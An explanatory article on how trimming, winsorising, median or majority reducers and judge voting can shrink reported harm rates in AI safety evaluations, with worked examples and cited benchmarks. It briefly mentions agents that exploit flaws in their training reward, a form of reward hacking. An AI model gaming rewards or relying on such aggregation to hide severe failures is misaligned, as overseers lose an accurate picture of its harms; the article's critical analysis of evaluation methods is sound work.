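# Trimming outlier episodes from AI evaluations and its effect on reported harm rates

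## What are harm rates, outliers and trimmed means?

An AI safety evaluation runs a model on many test tasks and records how much harm results. An episode is one complete run of a model on one task, such as a long conversation with a simulated user or a job in which the model operates software or steers a robot arm. A human grader or a second model (a "judge") reads the record and gives the episode a severity score, which is 0 when nothing harmful happened and rises with the damage. Evaluators usually summarize these scores, often as a single number. The choice of summary matters most when nearly all episodes are harmless and a handful are very bad.

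Statisticians have long handled data dominated by a few extreme values by deleting those values, or replacing them with less extreme ones, and then taking the average. This works well in many fields. With harm scores, the extreme values come from the worst episodes, so either method lowers the reported harm and can remove the severe failures from the figure entirely.

### Harm rate and mean harm

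The harm rate is the number of episodes whose severity reaches a stated threshold, divided by the number of all episodes. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest version in a safety benchmark for robots controlled by general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. It labels each run as harmful or not and divides the harmful runs by the total. Six leading models had harm rates between 9.06% and 76.92%. The rate gives every harmful run the same weight, whether the robot drops a phone into a bowl of water or carries a knife over a person's hand, which the benchmark treats as potential harm.

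Mean harm is the average severity over all episodes, harmless ones included. It goes up when harm becomes more frequent, and also when the same number of harmful episodes get worse. It splits into two factors:

mean harm = (share of episodes with any harm) × (average severity of the harmful episodes)

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) base their safety score on the probability that an agent violates a constraint multiplied by the expected severity of a violation. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and a task with several violations gets the weight of the most severe one. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

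An evaluator can report both a rate and an average from the same scores. In Bloom, an Anthropic tool (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025), a judge model scores every run from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed some behaviour, such as sabotage. The headline figure is the share of runs that score 7 or above, and the tool can also give the average score. A run that scores 7 adds as much to the share as one that scores 10, while a run that scores 6 adds nothing.

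Models with the same failure rate can differ considerably in how severe their failures are. The best evidence on this concerns factual errors rather than harm. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight language models and had judges score every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6% of questions, but DeepSeek's errors thinned out much more slowly towards the severe end of the scale. According to Wang's fitted slopes, the number of errors in the upper part of the scale fell about 4.5-fold with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek and about 13-fold for Ministral.

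### A set of 1,000 episodes

Suppose an evaluator runs a model through 1,000 episodes and gets these scores. The numbers are invented, but trimming causes problems for distributions with this shape.

| Severity score | Episodes | Total severity | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 970 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 15% |
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 24% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 61% |
| All | 1,000 | 165 | 100% |

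Mean harm is 165/1,000 = 0.165. The rate of any harm is 3%, and the rate of severity 10 or more is 0.5%. The 30 harmful episodes have an average severity of 5.5, and multiplying that by the 3% rate also gives the mean of 0.165. One of the 1,000 episodes accounts for 61% of the total harm.

That last figure depends on the strong assumption that a score of 100 means a hundred times as much harm as a score of 1. With Rabanser and colleagues' weights in place of 1, 10 and 100, the worst episode would account for only 11% of the total. Many severity scales compress the most serious harms even more. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses a scale from 1, for essentially no consequences, to 7, for outcomes such as death, permanent disability or complete financial ruin. A brief inconvenience scores 2. Averaging these scores treats one death as equal to three and a half brief inconveniences, so the scale has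 already reduced the influence of extreme harms before any trimming. The number of levels matters too. When Wang merged nine severity levels into five, the new ranking of models by tail slope had a correlation of only 0.16 with the old one.

Data like these are right-skewed, meaning that most values are low and a few are very high. The high values raise the mean above the median, which is the middle value when the data are sorted. In an example from the statistical handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, 10,000 random numbers from an exponential distribution, a common skewed distribution, have a mean of 1.001 and a median of 0.684. The median depends only on the order of the values, so making the largest ones even larger doesn't change it. According to NIST, it isn't obvious which of the two better describes a typical value in skewed data.

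For harm, the total may matter more than the typical episode. The median of the 1,000 scores is 0, which describes a typical episode well. But estimating how much harm the next thousand episodes will cause requires the mean, because it is the only average that gives the total when multiplied by the number of episodes.

### Averages on sorted scores

The other estimators require sorting the n scores from the lowest, x(1), to the highest, x(n). A trimmed mean deletes the k most extreme scores and averages the rest. A winsorised mean replaces the k most extreme scores with the nearest remaining score, then averages all n. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores. The table gives the upper-end versions of trimming and winsorising, which leave the low scores unchanged. It applies each formula to eight scores: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 40.

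| Estimator | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | [x(1) + … + x(n)] / n | 6 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | [x(1) + … + x(n−k)] / (n−k) | 1.14 |
| Winsorised mean, k = 1 | [x(1) + … + x(n−k) + k·x(n−k)] / n | 1.38 |
| Median (n even) | [x(n/2) + x(n/2 + 1)] / 2 | 1 |
| Interquartile mean (n divisible by 4) | [x(n/4 + 1) + … + x(3n/4)] / (n/2) | 1.25 |

With an odd number of scores the median is simply the middle one.

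Textbooks more often trim both ends. In *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) define the estimator as the average of the n − 2k values left after dropping the k smallest and the k largest. With k = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and with k as large as possible it is the median. They credit the statistician John Tukey with proposing both trimmed and winsorised means in 1962 for data contaminated by outliers. Symmetric trimming suits symmetric data, but the low end of a set of harm scores is a long row of zeros, so trimming can remove something that matters only at the upper end.

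The choice among these estimators also changes the result on real data. The documentation of robsurvey, a package for the statistical language R, gives an example using the hospital stays of 70 patients, a few of whom stayed very long. The median stay is 8 days. Deleting the longest 5% of stays gives a mean of 9.3 days, winsorising the same 5% gives 10.4, and winsorising only the longest stay gives 11.4.

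The interquartile mean is familiar in machine learning largely through *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), which compared algorithms that learn by trial and error, for instance on 26 Atari games. A few outlying games could dominate the mean, while an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without affecting the median. The paper used the interquartile mean as a compromise between the two. It suits scores that spread over the whole range, but it is always 0 when at least three quarters of the scores are 0, as in most harm data.

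### Bias, variance and breakdown

An estimator is a rule for estimating an unknown quantity from a sample. Here the quantity is the mean harm over all the episodes the model would produce under the same conditions. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average result over repeated samples and the true value. Variance measures how much the result varies from one sample to the next.

The ordinary mean is unbiased, but its variance can be large when the data are skewed. If the shares in the 1,000-episode set match the true ones, one episode in a thousand reaches severity 100 and the true mean harm is 0.165. About 37% of new samples of 1,000 would then contain no such episode, and their mean harm would be near 0.065. Another 18% would contain two, and their mean would be near 0.265.

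Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, puts the two kinds of error together:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

A biased estimator can have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one if its squared bias is smaller than the variance it removes. An estimator is robust if a small share of wrong or extreme values can move it only a little. Robust estimators of the mean of a skewed distribution generally accept some bias in exchange for lower variance.

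The breakdown point is a cruder measure of robustness. Farrell and Salibian-Barrera, in *A Comparison of Several Robust Estimators for a Finite Population Mean*, define it as the largest proportion of arbitrary values a data set can contain before the estimator becomes unbounded. It is zero for the ordinary mean, because a single extreme value can move the mean by any amount. It is close to one half for the median, and about 5% for a mean that drops 5% of the values at each end. A maximum severity score limits how far one value can move the ordinary mean. If the maximum is 100, one false score can raise the mean of 1,000 episodes by at most 0.1, though that is still a serious error when the true mean is about that size.

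### Outliers that stand for others

Whether robustness is desirable depends on what the extreme values are. Survey statisticians face this question with incomes, farm sizes and company turnovers, and mostly use a distinction that R. L. Chambers drew in 1986. A representative outlier, in the definition that Farrell and Salibian-Barrera quote, is a sample element whose value "has been correctly recorded and that cannot be regarded as unique". Similar cases exist in the unsampled part of the population. A non-representative outlier is either a mistake, such as a coding error, or a true value that is unique to one element.

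Errors and representative outliers need different treatment. Ren and Chambers (2002), in *Outlier Robust Imputation of Survey Data via Reverse Calibration*, compare errors to missing data. The recorded value is wrong, so the statistician asks the respondent again or fills in a plausible substitute. A representative outlier is a correct value, so a second interview would only confirm it. The statistician keeps it in the data and deals with it at the estimation stage, for example by limiting how far it can move the total.

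If the judge model scored an episode 100 because it misread a harmless transcript, the correct score is 0 and mean harm is 0.065. Leaving the score in overstates harm two and a half times, and removing it corrects the error. If the evaluated model really did what the score implies, 0.165 is the right average for the sample, and removing the episode discards 61% of the harm that the evaluation found. Removing the episode gives the same mean, 0.065, in both cases.

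The loss also grows as people use the model more. Each of the 70 hospital patients represented about 35 people in a population of 2,479. If users run a model a million times on tasks like those in the test, each of the 1,000 test episodes represents 1,000 runs, so the best single estimate from this sample is 1,000 episodes of severity 100. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one case, but an estimate of zero would be worse.

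Chambers's other category, the correct but unique value, is harder to apply to AI evaluations. A country may have only one steelworks of a certain size, so once a survey has counted it, there are no others like it to estimate. A model's episodes don't come from a fixed list like this. Evaluators can run the same task again and users will run similar ones, so a severe episode with a correct score should normally count as representative unless someone can show why it could not recur.

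The choice of estimator also depends on its purpose. Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont, in Statistics Canada's journal, point out that classical robust statistics usually aims to describe the "inliers", the bulk of the data that one well-behaved process generated. A high breakdown point is useful for that. A business survey is meant to estimate the total for the whole population, including large firms, after checkers have corrected the measurement errors. They write that estimators with a high breakdown point are generally inappropriate for this purpose because they can produce large biases. Mean harm is also a whole-population quantity, but evaluators often average scores without first checking them as a statistics office would.

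Without that checking, a statistician can rarely tell from the number alone which kind of outlier it is. Statistics Netherlands' *Representative outliers* defines a representative outlier by what the statistician assumes, namely that the observation is correct and that the population contains similar elements. Farrell and Salibian-Barrera think it is difficult, if not impossible, for a practitioner to classify an odd value from the sample. *Small Area Estimation with Linked Data* (2019) shows that when a computer matches records to the wrong person, the resulting outliers look much like real ones on a scatterplot. A trimming rule uses only the rank of a score, so it removes both kinds.

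## Where do AI evaluations drop or damp extreme results?

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by trial and error, openly trim their results, and some trim safety figures the same way. The documented damping in language-model evaluations is less direct, because evaluators combine several attempts at a task, or several judges' scores, into one score before they average anything.

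### The interquartile mean in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning experiment usually trains the same algorithm several times from different random starting points, called seeds. Each run produces a separate agent, whose score is normally an average over many episodes, so trimming these scores removes whole training runs rather than single episodes.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean because training takes so much computing time that most studies had only 3 to 10 runs per task. Five runs on each of 50-odd Atari games took more than 1,000 days of GPU time. To test how unreliable results from so few runs could be, they trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games of the Atari 100k benchmark, then drew smaller sets of runs at random. The usual summary, the median across games, needed roughly 50 to 100 runs to be dependable. The interquartile mean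 had much narrower confidence intervals and needed far fewer runs to show a given improvement.

Some AI evaluations pool the runs from all tasks and then discard the lowest and highest quarters, which removes very high scores on a few games. On the game James Bond, two algorithms scored above 50 on a scale where a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

The same paper recommended two other tools that keep more of the bad results. A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each value, so failed runs remain visible at the low end. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score. With a target of 1, scores of 1 and 50 both have no shortfall, while a score of 0.2 has a shortfall of 0.8. The optimality gap suits a safety evaluator better than deleting the best and worst quarters of runs, because it limits the influence of extreme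 successes but still counts failures in full.

The interquartile mean is still in regular use. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) applies it to Atari 100k because Breakout, Boxing and Krull are easy for these agents and would otherwise inflate the mean. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside the optimality gap throughout a study of 114 datasets. AI safety research also uses it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies agents that exploit flaws in their training reward. Its significance test uses nine seeds, discards the two best and the two worst, and averages the middle five.

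### Rare failures that trimming removes

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the discarded runs can be a real part of an algorithm's behaviour. Their example is DQN, an algorithm that combines trial-and-error learning with a neural network. In nearly every environment they tested, a small share of DQN agents failed catastrophically. Some agents in a moon-landing simulation flew off into space and collected penalties until the episode was cut short. In a task with a cliff, a few learned to jump off immediately every time. They write that removing such agents means "simply ignoring" the algorithm's "shortcomings".

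Patterson and colleagues also show how easily a small experiment can miss these failures. On PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN's training runs performed very badly, so the chance that ten runs include none of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. More runs solve this problem for the ordinary mean, and they found 30 sufficient in this case, but more runs don't solve it for the interquartile mean. If 5% of runs fail, the failures almost always fall within the discarded bottom quarter, however many runs there are. They slightly shift which runs count as the middle half, but how badly they failed makes no difference.

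Animal researchers sometimes exclude subjects that perform poorly in a maze. Patterson and colleagues note that biologists have identified genes behind poor performance on particular tasks, which gives researchers a reason to exclude such animals. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable knowledge about which agents to leave out.

They still think the interquartile mean makes sense across a collection of environments, where some games are almost trivial and others nearly impossible, and they report that its proposers intended it for this use. But the standard calculation pools all runs of all games before trimming, so it also removes an algorithm's failed runs on a game that it usually plays well.

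The results in *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) show this effect. SUN is a method in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments by picking goals that are both new to it and within reach. The main version multiplies a novelty score by a reachability score, and a variant adds the two. Each method had 260 runs, with 20 seeds in each of 13 environments, and the interquartile mean discards the lowest 65 and the highest 65. The table compares SUN with two rival methods on coverage, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of an environment the agent visits during training. AntMaze-H is one of the two hardest mazes.

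| Method | Interquartile mean, all environments | Mean ± standard deviation, AntMaze-H |
|---|---|---|
| SUN, multiplying | 0.860 | 0.32 ± 0.06 |
| SUN, adding | 0.841 | 0.09 ± 0.25 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.19 ± 0.01 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |

The adding variant ranks second of seven methods by interquartile mean but fifth by median coverage. Yang and colleagues explain that it collapses on some seeds of the two hardest mazes, and that the interquartile mean trims those seeds while the mean and median include them.

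In Agarwal and colleagues' protocol, a few collapsed runs can affect the median, even though medians normally ignore extremes. The protocol averages each task's runs, then takes the median of those averages. A collapsed run lowers its task's average, and enough of them can change the median.

Yang and colleagues consider the interquartile mean a good measure of typical performance and report the other summaries alongside it. Those other summaries are a better guide for someone choosing a method for a job where a collapse in performance would do serious harm.

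*R2R2* (2026) found a similar discrepancy: its method for training agents that reuse their experience intensively led its competitors by more in the mean than in the interquartile mean. The paper's explanation is that the competitors sometimes fail catastrophically, and discarding the bottom quarter of scores hides this. The wider lead also makes the new method look better, but the arithmetic behind the explanation is sound.

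### Trimmed safety figures

Most of these studies trimmed a game score or another measure of performance. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trim a safety rate instead in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each method with ten seeds, tested each controller on 1,000 episodes, and reported both the overall share of safe episodes and the interquartile mean of the ten controllers' safety rates. In one task, a simulated drone flies a loop under a 3-metre ceiling. CPO was safe in 70.0% of all episodes, but its interquartile mean was 83.3%. Another method was safe in 99.9% of episodes and had an interquartile mean of 100%, so its trimmed figure shows no violations.

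The interquartile mean can also be lower than the overall rate. On a lane-keeping task, a method called SAC-Lag was safe in 30.0% of episodes, but its interquartile mean was 16.7%.

A simple example reproduces the CPO and SAC-Lag figures exactly. Suppose seven of ten controllers are always safe and three never are, so the overall safety rate is 70%. Trimming two safe and two unsafe controllers leaves five safe ones out of six, or 83.3%. If three are always safe and seven never are, the overall rate is 30% and the trimmed rate is one in six, or 16.7%. Trimming both ends pulls the result towards what most controllers do, so it overstates safety when failures are in the minority, as they usually are in a system that someone intends to release.

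Yun and colleagues print the untrimmed rate and the worst violation in the same table, so a reader can see what the trimming removed. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) also report untrimmed results, in their case for the number of times a simulated robot falls while it learns. This is close to a count of harm, because a real robot's fall can break hardware or injure a bystander. Their plots use the interquartile mean, but their tables give the ordinary mean over all ten seeds. They note that fall counts are heavy-tailed across seeds, meaning that a few seeds can have far more falls than the rest. One method they compared averaged 1,298 falls on a simulated running robot, with a standard deviation of 2,492. Because a count can't go below zero, a spread that large means that a few of the ten seeds had most of the falls. An interquartile mean would discard the two worst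 seeds.

### Repeated attempts at one task

None of these studies shows an AI company deleting severe episodes from the harm figures in a system card, the safety document that companies publish with a new model. For language models, there is better evidence that the software that turns raw scores into summary figures drops or damps extreme results.

Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An evaluator can have a model attempt each task several times, and Inspect then uses a "reducer" to combine the scores into one per task. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* page, the default reducer is the mean, which neither drops nor damps anything. The evaluator can choose a different one. Suppose five attempts at a task have severity scores of 0, 0, 1, 10 and 100:

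| Reducer | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mean | average of all scores | 22.2 |
| median | middle score | 1 |
| mode | most common score | 0 |
| majority | score held by more than half of the attempts | no score |
| max | highest score | 100 |

The median of five scores ignores the size of the two highest and two lowest, which amounts to trimming 40% at each end, compared with 25% for the interquartile mean. The mode suppresses extreme severity scores even more, because harmless attempts all score 0 while harmful ones tend to get different scores. The majority rule leaves this task unscored, and Inspect normally skips unscored results when it calculates averages, so the mean would exclude the task.

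When the score is simply harmful or harmless, the median, mode and majority rules all give the same answer for five attempts: the task counts as harmful if at least three attempts were. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing harm on each attempt, independently of the others. The probability of at least three harmful attempts is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

The evaluation would report harm on about 0.9% of tasks, although 10% of the attempts were harmful and about 41% of the tasks had at least one harmful attempt. The loss is greatest when harm is rare:

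| Chance of harm per attempt | Tasks harmful by majority of five | Tasks with at least one harmful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |

Running more attempts makes the majority figure less accurate. With eleven attempts per task and the same 10% chance, the majority rule would give a harm rate of about 0.03% of tasks. Doubling the testing to be more careful would therefore make the model look almost thirty times safer.

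The calculation assumes that every task carries the same risk. If the model always caused harm on one task in ten and never on the others, 10% of attempts would still be harmful, but the majority rule would report a 10% harm rate. The rule removes occasional harm but keeps harm that recurs reliably on particular tasks. This is reasonable for measuring how a model usually answers a question, and Inspect's documentation shows the mode reducer in an example based on GPQA, a set of science questions. It is less suited to measuring harm, because a user who receives a harmful response doesn't benefit from the good responses on other attempts.

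Inspect's max reducer keeps the highest score from repeated attempts at a task, so its effect on harm rates depends on how the evaluator codes the scores. It keeps the worst attempt if higher scores mean more harm, but the best attempt if 1 means a safe response and 0 a harmful one. Under the second coding, a task counts as harmful only when every attempt was harmful. With five independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of harm, that happens on 0.001% of tasks. An evaluator who codes safety as success needs the pass_k reducer, which estimates the probability that every attempt succeeds. Inspect can also keep every score in a list or count how often each outcome occurred across all attempts, so evaluators don't have to lose the rare cases.

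### Panels of judges

Evaluators also combine scores when several judge models read the same transcript. According to UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* page, Inspect's built-in graders roughly take the mode of the scores when an evaluator uses more than one grading model. A majority rule is easier to justify here than across repeated attempts, where each harmful result is a separate event that really happened. When five judges score the same event, a lone high score may just be a mistake.

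*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, uses the median of three judges' scores so that if one judge is unusually strict or lenient, the other two determine the result. The paper describes the median as the equivalent of majority voting for scores on a continuous scale.

Some evaluators apply the same rules to harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) has five language models rate medical answers on seven kinds of harm and takes the median rating. A case counts as critical if the median reaches 0.4, which requires at least three of the five models to rate it that high. If two models give the maximum rating and the other three see no problem, the median is 0. The paper reports that, across 2,849 samples, the median reduces inflated scores and still detects critical cases. That is reassuring for harms that most judges recognise, but it is weaker evidence about failures that only one or two would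 notice.

The voting rule matters more when judges disagree often, as they did in *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a method for restoring safe behaviour in modified open-weight models. All its headline safety figures use the majority vote of three judges. Any two judges agreed between 36% and 53% of the time, and all three agreed on only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses, so the voting rule affects the result for most responses.

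In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 episodes contain a severe but subtle failure, each of three judges spots such a failure 30% of the time, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless episodes. If the judges err independently, a majority rule finds about 2 of the 10 failures and raises about 7 false alarms. A rule that counts an episode as harmful whenever any judge flags it finds 6 or 7 of the failures but raises about 141 false alarms. Neither count is a good estimate of the harm rate, but the second rule is more useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read.

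Some AI systems also trim judges' scores explicitly, though the clearest example screens DNA orders rather than evaluating a model's behaviour. *CRC-Screen* (2026) has five language models rate how hazardous an order is, drops the highest and lowest ratings, and averages the other three. Part of the stated reason is that the system fills in 0.5 when a model fails to return a valid score, and trimming limits the influence of that placeholder. Trimming also prevents a single model's rating, however high, from raising the average much.

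### Caps built into software and test design

Evaluators may also borrow habits from online experiments, in which companies compare versions of a website or app. Statsig's *Winsorization* page describes software that by default caps values at the 99.9th percentile to reduce noise from logging errors and bad actors. Users can also set a fixed maximum, such as $10,000 of purchases per day. Such a cap makes sense when a company is testing a new button and an enormous purchase is probably a bot or a bug. Applying one to severity scores would mean treating the worst episodes as probable errors before anyone had read them. Nothing in Statsig's documentation suggests that AI evaluators use its software for harm scores.

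A time limit can also damp extreme results, even when no scores are removed or adjusted. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must get up a hill, early experiments let an agent continue until it succeeded, which could take thousands of steps. Later versions stopped every episode after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues compared limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps for one algorithm and found that the shorter limits clipped the worst results, making average performance look better and much less variable. An AI agent test that stops after a fixed number of actions could similarly understate harm if the damage builds up over a long session. Keeping every score would not correct this, because the test would end before the worst damage occurred.

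## How much does trimming or winsorising lower a harm figure?

Trimming or winsorising can lower a harm figure by anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending mostly on how the share of episodes trimmed compares with the share that are harmful. The formulas below assume that the evaluator trims or winsorises only the upper end of the distribution, unless they mention both ends. Most give the value an estimator approaches as the number of episodes grows.

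### Harm scored yes or no

Suppose a harmful episode scores 1, a harmless one scores 0, and the model's true harm rate is p. The mean score approaches p as the number of episodes grows. Suppose an evaluator instead deletes the highest-scoring share α of the episodes and averages the rest.

Gribkova and Helmers (2008), in *On the M fewer than N bootstrap approximation to the trimmed mean*, give the general formula for what a trimmed mean estimates, which is the average of the sorted values between the two cuts. With yes/no scores, the sorted list is a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, and the ones make up a share p of the total. Deleting from the top removes ones first. If p is larger than α, a share p − α of harmful episodes survives among the 1 − α that remain:

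trimmed harm rate = (p − α) / (1 − α)

If p is equal to α or smaller, every harmful episode is gone and the result is 0.

Winsorising replaces the top scores with the highest score outside the top share. When p is larger than α, that score is 1. The evaluator replaces ones with ones, and the rate stays at p. When p is equal to α or smaller, the replacement score is 0 and the rate falls to 0. With α at 1%, the two methods give these results:

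| True harm rate | After trimming | After winsorising |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 3% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

A 1% trim deletes one episode in a hundred, however many were harmful. This barely changes the harm rate of a model that causes harm in half of its episodes, but it deletes half of the harmful episodes for a model that causes harm in 2% of them. If a model causes harm in 0.9% of episodes, both trimming and winsorising at 1% reduce its harm rate to zero, the same as that of a model that never causes harm.

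Trimming therefore lowers the harm rate most for the safest models. In the robot benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, which does no trimming, the lowest harm rate was 9.06% and the highest was 76.92%, about 8.5 times as high. Trimming 5% of episodes would lower these rates to 4.3% and 75.7%, making the highest almost 18 times the lowest. Trimming 10% would lower them to 0% and 74.4%.

In a finite sample, a model can fall on either side of the threshold by chance. With 1,000 episodes, a 1% rule applies to the top ten, so the winsorised rate is 0 if ten episodes are harmful and 1.1% if eleven are. If the true rate is exactly 1%, about 42% of samples contain eleven or more harmful episodes and give a winsorised rate of at least 1.1%, while the rest give 0. Even at a true rate of 1.5%, about 12% of samples give 0.

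The usual error bars don't account for this. Stigler (1973) proved in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean* that a trimmed mean follows the normal bell curve in large samples only if the cut falls at a uniquely defined percentile. When p equals α, the cut falls in the gap between 0 and 1, where no single value marks the percentile. Stigler warned that inferences from a trimmed mean can then be severely biased. Gribkova and Helmers add that the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing samples from the data, fails in the same situation. A bootstrap that draws much smaller samples still works. They mention grouped data as a case where such gaps arise, and this includes severity scores that take only a few values.

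### Graded severity

With graded scores, capping is the easier of the two methods to analyse. *On Searls’ winsorized mean for skewed populations* describes it for positive, skewed data: the statistician replaces every observation above a cut-off with the cut-off itself, then averages. Write X for an episode's severity, c for the cap, and (X − c)+ for the amount by which X exceeds c, which is 0 if it doesn't. Then

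capped score = X − (X − c)+

and averaging over all episodes gives

capped mean = mean harm − E[(X − c)+]

where E stands for the expected value. The loss is the expected excess over the cap. It equals the share of episodes above the cap multiplied by their average overshoot. If one episode in a thousand scores 100 and the cap is 10, that episode alone lowers the mean by 90/1,000, or 0.09.

*Separate versus Pooled Winsorization in Difference-in-Differences* (Chao, Hu and Huang, 2026) derives the bias in the mean when both ends are winsorised. The bias is the amount the mean rises when low values move up to the lower cutoff, minus the amount it falls when high values move down to the upper cutoff. Harm scores can't go below 0 and most already equal 0, so nothing moves up and the bias can only be downward.

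For trimming, let μ be the true mean harm and M the average severity of the top share α. Deleting that share removes αM from the total and leaves 1 − α of the episodes:

trimmed mean = (μ − αM) / (1 − α)

loss from trimming = α(M − μ) / (1 − α)

loss from winsorising = α(M − c)

In the last line, c is the score at the cut. The upper winsorised mean is never lower than the trimmed mean, because it adds back a share α of episodes with score c, and none of the remaining episodes scores above c.

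How much either method lowers the mean depends on the tail, meaning how quickly high scores become rare. In an exponential distribution they become rare fast, and scores above any cap exceed it on average by the mean of the whole distribution. If the mean is 1, the top 5% of scores are those above 3.0, and they average 4.0. Winsorising them to 3.0 lowers the mean by 0.05 × 1, or 5%. Trimming them lowers it by 0.05 × 3.0 / 0.95, or 15.8%.

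A Pareto distribution has a heavier tail than an exponential. The chance that a score exceeds x is (m/x)ᵃ, where m is the lowest possible score and a smaller a gives a heavier tail. With m = 1 and a = 1.5, the mean is 3. The top 1% of scores lie above 21.5, average 64.6, and account for more than a fifth of all the harm. Trimming that 1% lowers the mean by 20.8%, and winsorising it lowers the mean by 14.4%. A 1% trim therefore lowers the Pareto mean by a larger percentage than a 5% trim lowers the exponential mean.

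| Severity distribution | Trim 1% | Winsorise 1% | Trim 5% | Winsorise 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.7% | 1.0% | 15.8% | 5.0% |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 9.1% | 5.0% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 20.8% | 14.4% | 33.5% | 24.6% |
| Pareto, a = 1.2 | 45.9% | 38.7% | 58.6% | 50.6% |

These percentages understate the loss for most safety evaluations, because both distributions assume that every episode does some harm. If only 3% of episodes are harmful, the top 1% of all episodes is the worst third of the harmful ones. With exponential severities among the harmful episodes, a 1% trim then removes about 70% of mean harm instead of 4.7%, and winsorising removes 33% instead of 1%. With Pareto severities and a = 1.5, the losses are about 69% and 46%, so trimming removes about the same share under either distribution. The losses are this large mainly because most episodes do no harm,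 so an evaluator can't assume that a 1% trim has little effect just because the severities look mild.

### Results for the 1,000 episodes

The invented set of 1,000 episodes has a mean harm of 0.165. A 1% rule affects its ten highest scores, which are the 100, the four 10s and five of the twenty-five 1s.

Trimming removes ten episodes and leaves 990, of which 20 have severity 1, so the mean is 20/990, or 0.020. Winsorising keeps those ten episodes but changes their scores to 1, the highest remaining score, so the mean is 30/1,000, or 0.030. Trimming therefore lowers mean harm by 88%, and winsorising lowers it by 82%. Both methods also reduce the share of episodes with severity 10 or more from 0.5% to zero.

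| Episodes treated | Trimmed mean | Winsorised mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 1 (0.1%) | 0.065 | 0.075 |
| 5 (0.5%) | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 10 (1%) | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 29 (2.9%) | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| 30 (3%) | 0 | 0 |
| 50 (5%) | 0 | 0 |

Most of the reduction in mean harm comes from the first episode. Capping at the 99.9th percentile, the default in Statsig's software for website experiments, would change only that episode but still cut mean harm by more than half. Beyond five episodes, the winsorised mean stays the same because every replacement value is 1. It then drops straight to zero when all 30 harmful episodes are replaced, which is the same threshold effect as with yes/no scores.

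Trimming 5% therefore gives a figure of zero for every kind of harm, and so does taking the interquartile mean. An evaluator who published only that figure would report the same result for this model as for one that caused no harm in any episode.

How much trimming or winsorising lowers mean harm depends on the severity scale. With Rabanser and colleagues' weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 instead of 1, 10 and 100, a 1% trim would lower mean harm by 45% and winsorising would lower it by 19%. The rate of medium- or high-severity harm still falls to zero.

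### Trimming both ends

Trimming both ends equally introduces no bias when the data are symmetric. The values 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 have a mean of 5. Deleting the 9 lowers the mean and deleting the 1 raises it by the same amount, so the remaining three also average 5. In the formula of Chao and colleagues, the increase at the low end cancels the decrease at the high end. These changes can also cancel by coincidence at one trimming fraction in a skewed distribution, but they cancel at every fraction only if the distribution is symmetric.

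When data are skewed, trimming the low end as well only partly offsets the loss from trimming the high end. For the exponential distribution, trimming 5% at both ends lowers the mean by 11.2%, compared with 15.8% for trimming the upper end alone. The offset is even smaller for harm scores, which are mostly zeros, because removing a few zeros barely changes the mean. In the 1,000 episodes, trimming 1% at both ends gives 20/980, which still rounds to 0.020.

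Collecting more episodes doesn't remove the bias from trimming. Gribkova and Helmers (2011) point out in *Second Order Approximations for Slightly Trimmed Sums* that a mean calculated after trimming a fixed percentage of values is not a consistent estimator unless the distribution is symmetric. With an asymmetric distribution, it doesn't approach the true value as the sample grows, unless the trimmed share shrinks towards zero. Statisticians accept some bias in exchange for lower variance, and Oliveira and colleagues note that the number of values deleted sets this trade-off.

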